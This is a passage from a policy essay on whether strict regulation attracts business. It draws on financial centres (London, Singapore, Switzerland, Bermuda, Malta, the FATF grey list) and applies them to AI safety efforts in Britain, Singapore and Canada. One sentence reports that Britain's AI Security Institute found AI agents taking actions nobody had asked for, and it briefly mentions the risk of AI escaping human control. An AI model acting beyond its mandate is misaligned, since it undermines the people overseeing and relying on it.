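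The two results can both be partly right. Before 2007, a foreign company that left an American exchange usually had to keep following American reporting rules as long as it had at least 300 American shareholders. Companies that disliked the act could not easily escape it, so their share prices could fall without many of them leaving. The SEC made leaving easier in 2007, which helped companies that regretted listing but weakened the bond, because investors have less reason to trust a promise that a company can cancel at will.

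### London's "light touch" before 2008

British ministers promoted London as a city that had not followed the American example. In June 2006 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, told financiers that Britain had been right to avoid the road that led to Sarbanes-Oxley and to build on its "light touch" system. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised banks and markets, had a legal duty to take Britain's competitive position into account.

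London's business grew quickly under this system. The number of foreign companies on AIM rose from about 60 at the end of 2003 to about 350 at the end of 2007. Foreign banks moved trading operations to London, which handled about a third of the world's currency trading. In 2008, AIM's main index lost about 62 per cent of its value, twice the fall of the index of Britain's largest companies.

In September 2007, depositors queued to withdraw their savings from the mortgage bank Northern Rock. Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2008 that the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had systematically failed in its duty towards the bank. An FSA internal audit found that supervisors had planned to leave three years between full assessments of the bank. In March 2009, a review by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, traced such failures to supervisors' belief that markets corrected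 themselves and that a bank's own managers were best placed to judge its risks.

The FSA's 2011 report on Royal Bank of Scotland, which needed £45.5 billion of public money, mainly blamed the bank's managers, but it also found that the FSA had assigned too few people to supervise the bank. It described sustained political pressure on the FSA to regulate lightly and protect London's competitiveness. Turner, the FSA's chairman, thought that if the FSA had demanded more capital before the crisis, critics would have accused it of driving business away. Opponents of California's SB 1047 similarly warned that the bill would drive AI companies away.

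A city's law can attract business that does not benefit the public, as happened with Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that collapsed in September 2008. Lehman wanted to treat some short-term loans as sales so that its debts looked smaller. No American law firm would approve this, according to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, so Lehman obtained an opinion under English law and routed the deals through its London subsidiary. In mid-2008 the method removed about $50 billion from its reported balance sheet. London earned fees from the deals, while the risk fell on Lehman's creditors in many countries.

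Light regulation was not the only cause of the crisis, since banks also failed in the United States and Germany under different systems. It also seems to have mattered less to London's success than its promoters thought. After 2008 Parliament abolished the FSA, dropped the regulator's duty to consider competitiveness and tightened the rules for banks. Yet London's share of global currency trading rose to about 41 per cent in 2013. The city still had English law, working hours that overlap with Asia's and America's, and a large concentration of traders. In 2023 Parliament gave the FSA's successors a new secondary objective of supporting international competitiveness and growth.

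### Three places that sold strictness

Singapore has required its large local banks to hold more capital than the international minimum. The global rules that followed the crisis require core capital of at least 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, before extra buffers, and Singapore set the figure at 6.5 per cent. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has also punished banks publicly. In 2016 it closed the local arm of the Swiss bank BSI over the bank's role in the theft of money from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund. This was the first time since 1984 that MAS had withdrawn a merchant bank's approval.

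Singapore's fund managers looked after about S$6 trillion at the end of 2024, about two and a half times as much as ten years earlier, and roughly three-quarters of the money came from abroad. Strict supervision probably helped, but so did tax exemptions for many investment funds, including those of family offices, which manage the wealth of a single family. The number of such offices rose from about 400 in 2020 to more than 2,000 in 2024, while political trouble made Hong Kong, Singapore's main Asian rival, less attractive. Careful supervision should also have stopped some of the money that came in. In 2023 police uncovered a laundering ring with assets of about S$3 billion, and in 2025 MAS fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million over it.

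For decades, Swiss banks attracted foreigners by keeping their accounts secret from tax authorities. The United States forced a change by prosecuting the banks. UBS, the largest, paid $780 million in 2009, and about 80 smaller banks later paid a total of $1.36 billion. Switzerland agreed to exchange account data automatically with other countries and first did so in 2018. The number of banks fell from 327 in 2008 to under 240, but Switzerland remained the largest centre for wealth from abroad, with about $2.7 trillion in 2024, the consultancy BCG estimated. Many clients had evidently valued the country's stability, currency and private bankers as well as its secrecy. Asian centres grew faster, however, and Hong Kong had almost caught up by then.

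The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 tested what remained of Switzerland's reputation as a financial centre. Clients had withdrawn about 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022 after a series of scandals at the bank, despite good supervision elsewhere in the Swiss system. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2024 blamed years of mismanagement, but it also criticised the financial regulator for a 2017 concession that made the bank's capital look stronger than it was.

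Bermuda is the clearest example of a small place that gained access to a large market by improving its supervision. The island of about 64,000 people is a centre for reinsurance, the insurance that insurance companies buy to cover their largest losses. The EU's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, threatened this business because European regulators could treat reinsurance from poorly supervised places less favourably, for example by letting an insurer count it only if the reinsurer set assets aside as security. A place could avoid this by obtaining equivalence, which is the EU's recognition that its supervision achieves the same results as European supervision.

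The Bermuda Monetary Authority spent several years rewriting its capital, reporting and governance rules. In 2016 the EU granted Bermuda full equivalence in all three areas that Solvency II covers, which only Switzerland had also received. Bermudan groups could then sell reinsurance to Europeans on the same terms as EU companies, without needing a second group supervisor.

Bermuda exempted captives, the insurers that companies set up to insure themselves, from the stricter rules and kept a lighter regime for them. The EU also left captives out of its decision. Captives have no outside customers to reassure, so the stricter rules would have cost them money without bringing in business.

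Equivalence protected Bermuda's reinsurance industry but did not create it. American companies that could not buy liability insurance founded two large insurers there in the mid-1980s, and investors set up more after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. They chose Bermuda for its quick licensing, experienced underwriters and lack of a corporate income tax. It introduced one only in 2025, for large multinationals. Bermuda's reputation for insurance supervision also did not keep it off the EU's blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions, where it was listed for two months from March 2019.

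### What a bad name costs

The penalty for a bad reputation is easier to measure than the reward for a good one, because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes the names of offenders. The FATF sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It keeps a blacklist of countries that do not cooperate and a grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but a foreign bank may still decide that checking every payment from a listed country costs more than the business is worth.

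Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, studied mainly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Grey-listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the researchers had to separate the effect of grey-listing from the effects of those problems. They assembled 2,842 possible control variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and economic growth in various combinations. They then used a statistical technique called lasso to select the variables that best predicted capital flows, and again to select those that best predicted grey-listing. The final estimate controls for both sets.

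Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP when FATF grey-listed a country, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank loans and other flows each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, the average fall in inflows would be about $1.9 billion in a quarter.

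The estimate also depends on the length of the period examined around the listing. It falls to 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side of the announcement and rises to 8.2 per cent with four. Only 0.7 per cent of the observations involved a grey-listing, so a few countries have a large influence on the result. Money also began leaving several quarters before the announcement, which suggests that local investors expected trouble. Inflows recovered quickly after the initial fall.

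Earlier studies had found much weaker effects. Kida and Paetzold cite a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect on bank flows, and another, based on payment messages between banks, that found the number of payments to listed countries fell by 7 to 10 per cent. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, extended the lasso method to more data. They also tested for a sudden jump in flows at the moment of publication, when other conditions in the country should have changed little.

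| | Kida and Paetzold | Lagarda and Verastegui |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the estimates | 81, of which 28 grey-listed | 86, of which 45 grey-listed |
| Period | 2000–2017 | 2000–2024, with gaps |
| Fall in inflows, as a share of quarterly GDP | 7.6% | 1.3–2.6% |
| Quarterly loss for a country producing $100 billion a year | $1.9 billion | $325–650 million |

The later estimate is between a sixth and a third of the earlier one, but the loss is still substantial. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication alone, even though the evaluation takes many months and investors can often predict its result. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the drop to banks' compliance software, which typically raises a country's risk rating only when FATF publishes its list. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost. Banks that have cut ties with a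 country's banks must pay to restore those ties, and some may not think it worthwhile.

A jurisdiction's strong attractions can outweigh being on the grey list. The United Arab Emirates was listed from March 2022 to February 2024, yet its foreign direct investment rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to about $31 billion in 2023, according to UNCTAD. Dubai's low taxes and fast growth mattered more to those investors than the listing.

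These figures give little support to the case for competing on trustworthiness. The list only separates countries that fall below a minimum standard from everyone else, so a country far above the minimum is treated the same as one that barely meets it. The penalty gives governments a reason to reach an acceptable standard of supervision, but no reason to go far beyond it.

### Malta and the European crypto licence

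Companies that trade or store cryptocurrencies have chosen between regulators more recently. Malta tried to attract them in 2017 and 2018, calling itself the "Blockchain Island". Christopher Buttigieg, the chief supervision officer of the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt that the MFSA had persuaded the government to regulate the industry as it arrived. Malta passed its law in 2018, years before most of Europe. More than 180 companies registered, but only 13 obtained a licence.

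Malta's first attempt, a careful crypto law, resembled the strategy of a small country hoping to compete on strictness, but most of the industry left. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) then grey-listed Malta from June 2021 to June 2022 over money laundering and tax evasion in the wider economy. The law did not protect the country's overall reputation.

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) made Malta's licence far more valuable because a company licensed in any member state can serve the whole EU through passporting, a form of mutual recognition. Companies without a licence had to withdraw when the transition period ended on 1 July 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Licence, logo or lookalike?* (2026). Malta licensed the exchanges Gemini and Crypto.com, while Luxembourg licensed Coinbase. These companies wanted access to EU customers, whichever country's regulator granted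 it.

Passporting, which lets a company licensed in one EU country operate in all of them, weakens the reward for strict regulation. Suppose an exchange expects to earn 20 across the EU before paying for its licence, which costs 8 in a strict country and 5 in a lenient one. If customers cannot tell the licences apart, its income is the same with either, so it keeps 15 with the lenient licence and 12 with the strict one. The lenient regulator gains the company and its fees, while customers in all member states bear the risk of the regulator's mistakes. A scandal at a badly supervised company would also hurt strict regulators, because it would damage trust in every licence.

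The Icelandic bank Landsbanki used its home licence to take about £4.5 billion of deposits from some 300,000 British savers through an online brand called Icesave. Iceland, whose population was about the same size, was responsible for supervising the bank and insuring the deposits. When the bank collapsed in October 2008, the British government compensated the savers. The 2009 Turner Review concluded that Europe needed either more power for the countries where foreign banks did business or more supervision at European level.

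In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a review of how Malta's regulator, the MFSA, had licensed a crypto company. It found that the MFSA fully met expectations on staff and resources, largely met them on supervision, and only partially met them on licensing. The MFSA had approved the company before resolving material issues, including the company's business plan, conflicts of interest, computer security and controls against money laundering. The review concluded that the licensing process should have been more thorough.

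Both sides used the review to support their case. The MFSA announced that the review confirmed Malta's position as a "leading jurisdiction" in supervising digital assets. On 15 September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators proposed that ESMA itself should supervise major crypto companies, to prevent "regulatory shopping", according to the law firm Ashurst's *MICA AND CRYPTO REGULATION*. The head of the French regulator, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, went further. Reuters' *Exclusive-France threatens to block crypto licence 'passporting' in EU regulatory fight* (2025) reported that France did not rule out refusing licences from other member states, which the regulator called an "atomic weapon".

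The threat could change which licence the exchange chooses. If 4 of its 15 in profit came from France, a French refusal to recognise the lenient licence would cut its profit to 11, below the 12 it could earn with a strict licence. A stricter country can thus restore the value of good supervision by refusing to recognise licences from countries that supervise badly. Refusing would also damage the single market, and Barbat-Layani later called that outcome a "serious collective failure", according to PYMNTS, a payments news site.

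Two days after the proposal, the MFSA (2025) replied that central supervision was premature because the rules had applied for only nine months. It also warned that another layer of supervision could hinder competitiveness and innovation. Malta had financial reasons to resist. Bloomberg's *‘Blockchain Island’ Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026) reported that the plan would remove Malta's direct oversight of Crypto.com and Gemini. Buttigieg had said that the MFSA would carry out the review's recommendations by the end of September 2025, and he expected this to help Malta attract companies.

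In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the supervision of crypto companies from national regulators to ESMA. In October 2026 EU finance ministers agreed a narrower version, under which ESMA would supervise only the significant companies. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a lobbyist's newsletter, estimates that there are ten to fifteen of these and notes that national regulators together could pause most of ESMA's decisions. The ministers thus kept some of the control the Commission's plan would have taken from them. The law still needed the European Parliament's agreement.

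Singapore dealt with the same risk by turning business away. In June 2025 MAS told Singapore-based crypto companies with only overseas customers to get a licence or stop serving them, and said it would generally refuse the licence. It argued that it could not supervise activity that took place almost entirely abroad. Singapore gave up companies, staff and fees to avoid being associated with failures it could not prevent, which would be difficult for a government that measures success by the number of companies it attracts.

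### What made reputations pay, and which of this AI has

In finance, the people who lose money when supervision fails often decide where to invest. Foreign shareholders paid more for companies under American law because insiders might otherwise have stolen from them. AI developers also need outside capital, and Doidge and colleagues expect bonding, or voluntarily submitting to stricter law, to appeal to companies that do. But as with company charters, investors would pay more for developers under strict safety law only if accidents cost those developers enough.

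Repeated dealings help because customers can see a supplier's record and act on it. Insurers usually renew reinsurance every year and soon learn which reinsurers pay after a hurricane. Businesses that use AI every day can similarly judge its routine reliability, but not its safety against rare catastrophes.

AI has no equivalent of the grey list. The European Commission publishes the names of companies that have signed its codes of practice, but no international body with FATF's influence lists countries whose supervision of AI is inadequate. Even if such a list existed, it would work only if buyers acted on it. Banks act on FATF's list because regulators can fine them heavily for handling dirty money. A hospital that buys AI from a poorly supervised country faces no similar penalty unless its own government creates one.

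Some of the trust in financial centres is trust in public money. As lender of last resort, a central bank lends to banks that have sound assets but cannot repay everyone at once. Depositors who know this have less reason to panic or to examine the bank's supervisor closely. Switzerland's central bank lent Credit Suisse up to 168 billion francs, partly with a government guarantee, so that clients could get their money while UBS took over the bank. Iceland could not rescue its banks because their debts were mostly in foreign currency and several times larger than the country's economy.

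No government can do the same for an AI disaster, because money can compensate some victims but cannot reverse a pandemic or recover a stolen model. Like Iceland, a small country that hosted a frontier developer would be responsible for risks much larger than its budget. Its promise of safety would depend almost entirely on preventing accidents, and financial supervisors with far more experience have repeatedly failed at prevention.

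## Have Britain and Singapore won AI investment by offering safety?

Britain and Singapore both used the reputation of their financial regulators to attract banks and fund managers, and both are now trying to attract AI companies in a similar way. British ministers point to a public institute that tests the most capable models. Singapore's ministers point to testing tools, research meetings and a reputation for dealing fairly with all sides. Neither country has a law on frontier AI, so companies that choose them for safety are choosing them for expertise rather than strict rules.

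### Britain's offer since 2023

In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told a technology conference that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. That November he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration about the risks of frontier AI. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test the most capable models.

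Sunak did not create a regulator, and a week before the summit he said Britain would not rush to regulate. AISI could test a model only if the developer agreed to share it. The institute does not certify models as safe, so developers cannot advertise its approval. They also do not need a British office to take part. In May 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, to be near developers and to recruit there.

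The next government narrowed the institute's work and, in February 2025, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that it would stop studying bias and other social harms and would gain a team on criminal misuse. Meyer thought it might also stop studying the danger of AI escaping human control, but its testers have since found AI agents taking actions that nobody had asked for. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". On the same day, the government agreed with Anthropic, a developer known for its concern about safety, to explore using Claude in public services.

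In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £165 million for defences against biological threats, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect them. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits to use their models. The Treasury called this a vote of confidence in British leadership and said that the security spending would give investors confidence to build in Britain.

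The credits are weaker evidence than the figure suggests. They cost a developer less than their face value, because it charges more for its models than it spends running them. The laboratory can also spend them only on the donor's own products. The credits show that both companies want to work with British scientists, but they could do that from California. The same package adds £60 million to a public fund that invests in British AI companies, so if private investment rises after 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the safety spending or the subsidy attracted it.

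### How ministers courted Anthropic

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gave Britain an opening to attract AI companies. Washington had threatened to cut one of its best AI companies off from its suppliers over the terms of a $200 million contract, so a more predictable government had something to offer. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) called the American government's conduct a "hammer blow" to trust in American technology, at a time when many countries were already looking for alternatives.

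In early April 2026, Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* described British proposals ranging from a bigger London office to a dual stock listing in London and New York. National Technology's *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute* adds that the technology ministry drew up the proposals with Downing Street's backing, and that officials expected to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in late May. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, had already written to Amodei. Quinn's *Anthropic Announces Major UK Expansion* reports that Khan described London as a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment".

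The reported proposals did not include stricter supervision. British officials usually call rules "proportionate" when they have kept them light, and Khan used the word alongside promises of stability and support for innovation. The offer resembled the one Leicht had sketched for allied governments.

On 16 April Anthropic confirmed that it would take a new London office with room for about 800 people, four times its staff in the city. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called this a "vote of confidence in British expertise and vision", according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. Amodei's visit was more than a month away, and companies usually spend months negotiating a lease of that size. The government's proposals probably came too late to be the main reason for the expansion, though they may have encouraged Anthropic.

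Anthropic itself gave several reasons for expanding in Britain. CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026) quotes Pip White, who runs the company's business in northern Europe, as saying that Britain had ambitious businesses, "institutions that understand what's at stake with AI safety" and "an exceptional pool of AI talent". White also mentioned the growing number of European customers. Anthropic said it would work more closely with AISI as it expanded.

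White's statement is about the best direct evidence for Britain. A developer named safety institutions as an attraction, which López could not say of OpenAI's Madrid office. But White listed them alongside customers and talent without ranking the three, and a company that wants good relations with a host government has reason to praise its institutions. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) reports a more telling detail, also from White, that about 60 of the 200 or more people Anthropic already employed in London were AI safety researchers.

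The dual listing has not happened. In November Anthropic was preparing to list on the Nasdaq in New York, and Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* reports that it had hired an investment platform to offer the shares to British savers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warned that other American companies might copy this method, which SpaceX also used, and see no need for a London listing. Anthropic also kept fighting its blacklisting in the American courts. In October, after losing 2–1 before an appeals panel, it asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

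### Why AI companies are renting offices in London

Anthropic was one of many AI companies taking space in London. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet there in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024 (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). Property firms' counts differ, as the table shows, probably because they disagree about which tenants are AI companies.

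| Source | AI firms' leases in 2025 (sq ft) | AI firms' leases in 2026 (sq ft) |
|---|---|---|
| Constantin | 211,000 | 565,000 in four months |
| Knight Frank, reported in IREI's *AI firms lease more London office space in six months* (2026) | about 500,000 | 661,068 in six months |
| CBRE's *Central London Office Take-Up Rises in Q2 as AI Occupiers Drive Demand* (2026) | 317,979 | 705,371 in six months |

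All three counts show growth, ranging from a modest rise to a boom. A few tenants account for much of the growth. Anthropic and OpenAI together leased 254,000 square feet between April and June, 56 per cent of CBRE's total for AI firms in that quarter.

The growth was specific to AI. CBRE found that companies overall leased 14 per cent less space in central London in that quarter than a year earlier. But AISI opened in 2023, so it cannot easily explain a jump that came in 2026, when AI firms everywhere had far more money to spend than in 2024.

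Mike Wiseman of the property developer British Land gave CNBC a simpler explanation: "It's all about talent." He called London one of the few markets in the world that can support companies expanding abroad. British Land co-owns the building that Anthropic chose, so he has an interest in praising London, but no obvious interest in crediting its engineers instead of its safety institute.

The history of AI in London supports Wiseman. DeepMind's founders set up their laboratory there in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. OpenAI announced a London office, its first outside the United States, in June 2023, months before the Bletchley summit. The new offices are close to DeepMind and to large universities. Companies whose products have little to do with AISI's tests are also growing in London. Databricks, which sells data management software, took 139,000 square feet, nearly as much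 as Anthropic.

Some of London's gain may come at the expense of other British employers. Constantin reports that the arrivals are bidding up the pay of people local start-ups need. AISI hires from the same pool, and Parliament's business committee has named access to talent as one of the two things that made AISI's work possible. Attracting American laboratories could therefore make AISI harder to staff.

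### Who decides which models Britain may test

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards that only approved partners may use. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not submit the model to AISI before the launch, although it let similar American bodies test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

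Later that month, Stan (2026) explained why in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reporting that American officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. One official explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic declined to comment, but had said it was working with the US government to give foreign partners access as soon as possible.

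Anthropic's refusal shows how little its London office mattered, but it is not evidence that the company wanted to escape British oversight. Five months after Kendall had welcomed the expansion, Anthropic kept its best model from British testers simply because Washington asked. Britain had met the same obstacle in June, when the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that British officials asked for an exemption and Washington replied that there was "zero chance".

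The institute regained access on 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said it would again test models before release, and credited close work with the United States. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

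Customers who might pay extra for a model that AISI has tested need to know that the tests will happen. At present, either the developer or the American government can prevent the tests, and neither is accountable to Britain.

### Testing expertise and binding rules are different offers

Developers gain from AISI's tests because the institute employs more than a hundred technical experts, can draw on the state's knowledge of weapons and hacking, and may find a flaw before criminals do. Developers can also stop taking part whenever they like. That freedom makes the tests more attractive to them than a binding rule but less reassuring to everyone else, which limits how much trust AISI can create.

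In the October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors in 1833. Narayan concluded that expert institutions matter as much as laws. But those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, a power that AISI lacks even though it has the experts.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, incident reporting, or action when officials and a company disagree about a risk. It lists ten gaps in British law that the committee wants filled, including the lack of powers to stop a release, to demand independent checks of a company's safety claims and to compensate victims.

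The committee's economic argument differs from the one ministers make to foreign companies, because neither of the gains it describes requires an American developer to move to Britain. It expects trust to speed up the use of AI in British firms and public services, and cites OECD estimates that AI could raise labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. It also thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

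The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a frontier AI law on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that no single country could pass one, and that Britain might find it had "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also feared that AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

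Reynolds's fear seems to conflict with the idea that strict rules attract companies. If developers valued binding oversight, a law would make them keener to deal with Britain. But Reynolds was talking about products, and a developer that withheld a model from British customers could still keep its researchers in London. Apple, for example, has withheld features from Europeans without closing its European offices.

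*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article critical of regulation, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. The research found that developers released 7 per cent of models later in Britain than in the United States, or not at all, compared with 11 per cent in the EU. Britain therefore already has delays without a frontier AI law. If its rate rose to the EU's, developers would delay or withhold four more releases in every hundred, a real loss but a smaller one than losing access altogether. Developers might be less patient with Britain, though, because the EU is a much larger market.

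The government's position is not entirely consistent. In October 2026, according to Smith, it proposed amending a cyber security bill to let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests and punish those that refused. The power would apply when an energy company, data centre or similar operator relied on a developer's models. As a product rule, it would bind Anthropic equally in London and San Francisco.

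### Does copyright law already stop frontier training?

Narayan has argued that Britain does not need a law against the most dangerous AI because nobody can build it there. At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, Narayan said the country lacked the electricity and data centres needed, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model of the usual type. Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

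Lawyers disputed the legal part of this argument. Training a model involves copying huge numbers of texts and images. British law allows copying for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company needs a licence or material of its own. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position", and that the real obstacle was how hard and expensive it was to buy rights to so much material. A developer that trained without those rights would risk lawsuits from the owners but would probably not commit a crime.

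British courts have come closest to the question in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore avoid the British rule by training a model elsewhere, and British customers can still use it.

Copyright law thus works as a strict place rule. It seems to have deterred training in Britain without earning the country any premium, since few customers are likely to pay more for a model because its developer obeyed British copyright law. It protects authors and photographers rather than potential victims of an AI accident, so it is weak evidence of how developers would react to a strict safety regime. Still, it is the closest thing Britain has to a strict rule on frontier training, and ministers cite it as a reason that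 such training does not happen there.

The shortage of power is less disputed. By April 2026 OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, its large British data-centre project, and blamed energy costs and uncertain AI regulation. Quinn reports that OpenAI still announced a permanent London office for 544 staff, so it evidently valued Britain's researchers despite the country's electricity prices.

### How to tell whether safety drew companies to Britain

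Better evidence would begin with the work companies do in each city. About 30 per cent of Anthropic's London staff were safety researchers in April. That would suggest AISI had an influence only if the share across the whole company were much lower, say 10 per cent. Even then, safety researchers might have gone to London to work near DeepMind and the universities.

Comparing cities would help separate AISI's effect on investment from that of local talent. OpenAI announced an office in Zurich in December 2024 after hiring researchers there from Google DeepMind, and Switzerland had no equivalent of AISI. If frontier developers expanded as quickly in Zurich or Paris as in London, relative to the number of engineers in each city, AISI would have added little.

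Researchers could also compare companies within London. If safety expertise attracts investment, the developers whose models AISI tests should grow faster there than AI firms that never deal with it, such as makers of video or data software. Both groups have the same universities, taxes, language and rents, so a lasting difference in their growth would point to something like safety expertise. The leases to Databricks and others suggest no clear difference so far, but a few leases in one year are too little evidence to be sure.

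Finally, researchers could watch how developers respond when the offer changes. AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 might have led developers to cut hiring in London, but it lasted only weeks, too short for anyone to revise an office plan. An act of Parliament giving the institute legal powers would be a far better test. Faster growth in London than in Zurich would then support the claim that binding oversight attracts developers, while new limits on their work in London would count against it.

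### Singapore's "trusted hub"

Singapore has linked AI governance to its place in the world economy more explicitly than Britain has. Its second national AI strategy, from December 2023, aims to make the country an international partner on AI innovation and governance, and calls this "important for sustaining our international position as a trusted hub" (Yang, in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation*). Singapore was already a hub for finance, shipping and trade, and sustaining that position is a more modest goal than creating a new one.

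Singapore's main tool is AI Verify, which the government introduced in 2022. Companies can voluntarily use the software to check whether their AI systems give fair and robust results, then share a report with customers. It does not certify that a system is safe. In 2023 the government released the software for anyone to use and set up a foundation to develop it, with Google, IBM and Microsoft among the first members. A firm in Jakarta can therefore run the same tests as a firm in Singapore, so the tool can spread Singapore's ideas about testing without giving firms a reason to move there.

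Singapore also uses its position between the great powers to bring researchers together. In May 2025 more than a hundred experts from around the world published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. They reasoned that rival AI developers could share safety research, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. The document covers technical research but not policy. Yang considers this a weakness, because people who disagree about politics also disagree about what counts as safe, but the narrow scope probably made agreement possible.

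In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called for AI safeguards like those of civil aviation. Lee reports that Teo thought such arrangements would be needed "in time to come", and that Singapore would meanwhile develop better tests, strengthen its AI Safety Institute and advise companies on responsible use. Teo did not announce a law. Singapore has so far been much stricter with banks and crypto companies than with AI companies.

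Singapore's investment agency, the Economic Development Board (EDB), reported S$13.5 billion of commitments to invest in fixed assets, such as factories and equipment, for 2024, up from S$12.7 billion for 2023. The total covers every industry, and much of the money goes into semiconductor plants. The EDB does not say how much of it companies committed because they trusted Singapore's AI governance, so the figures don't show whether offering safety has won AI investment.

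### What drew AI companies to Singapore?

AI companies have reasons other than safety to choose Singapore. It uses English in business and government, has reliable courts, and taxes companies at 17 per cent before incentives. OpenAI, which announced an office there in October 2024, has pointed to how heavily Singaporeans use ChatGPT. But OpenAI had opened its first Asian office in Tokyo six months earlier, and Anthropic also chose Tokyo for its first, in 2025. Japan's much larger market seems to have mattered more to both companies than Singapore's longer record of AI testing tools.

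Political neutrality may be Singapore's strongest attraction, as Ang suggested. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore while American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI were complicating its funding. A company like Manus needs American and Chinese investors and customers to believe that Singapore's government will not favour either country. Trusting a government to treat companies impartially is different from trusting it to make their products safe, and Singapore could keep the first kind of trust without AI Verify.

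Hong Kong is a poor comparison for Singapore, even though it also has low taxes and English-speaking lawyers, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. It would be better to compare AI companies within Singapore that have different customers. Tax, language and neutrality affect hospital suppliers and game makers alike, so if only the hospital suppliers came faster after AI Verify began in 2022, the testing regime would be a plausible cause.

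The EDB could also publish its AI projects separately and ask each company which other cities it had considered. Answers from companies that chose Tokyo or Dubai would be as useful as those from companies that chose Singapore, and less likely to favor Singapore. A company's willingness to pay for recognition would be stronger evidence. If firms with offices in Singapore could charge foreign customers more than equally capable firms elsewhere that also passed AI Verify's tests, the higher price would be due to their location.

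### Canada's unfinished attempt

Canada tried to legislate more on AI than either country, with little result. In June 2022 its government proposed an AI and Data Act that would have imposed duties on developers of high-impact systems. In November 2024 it announced a safety institute with C$50 million over five years. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, so companies never had the chance to choose Canada for these rules.

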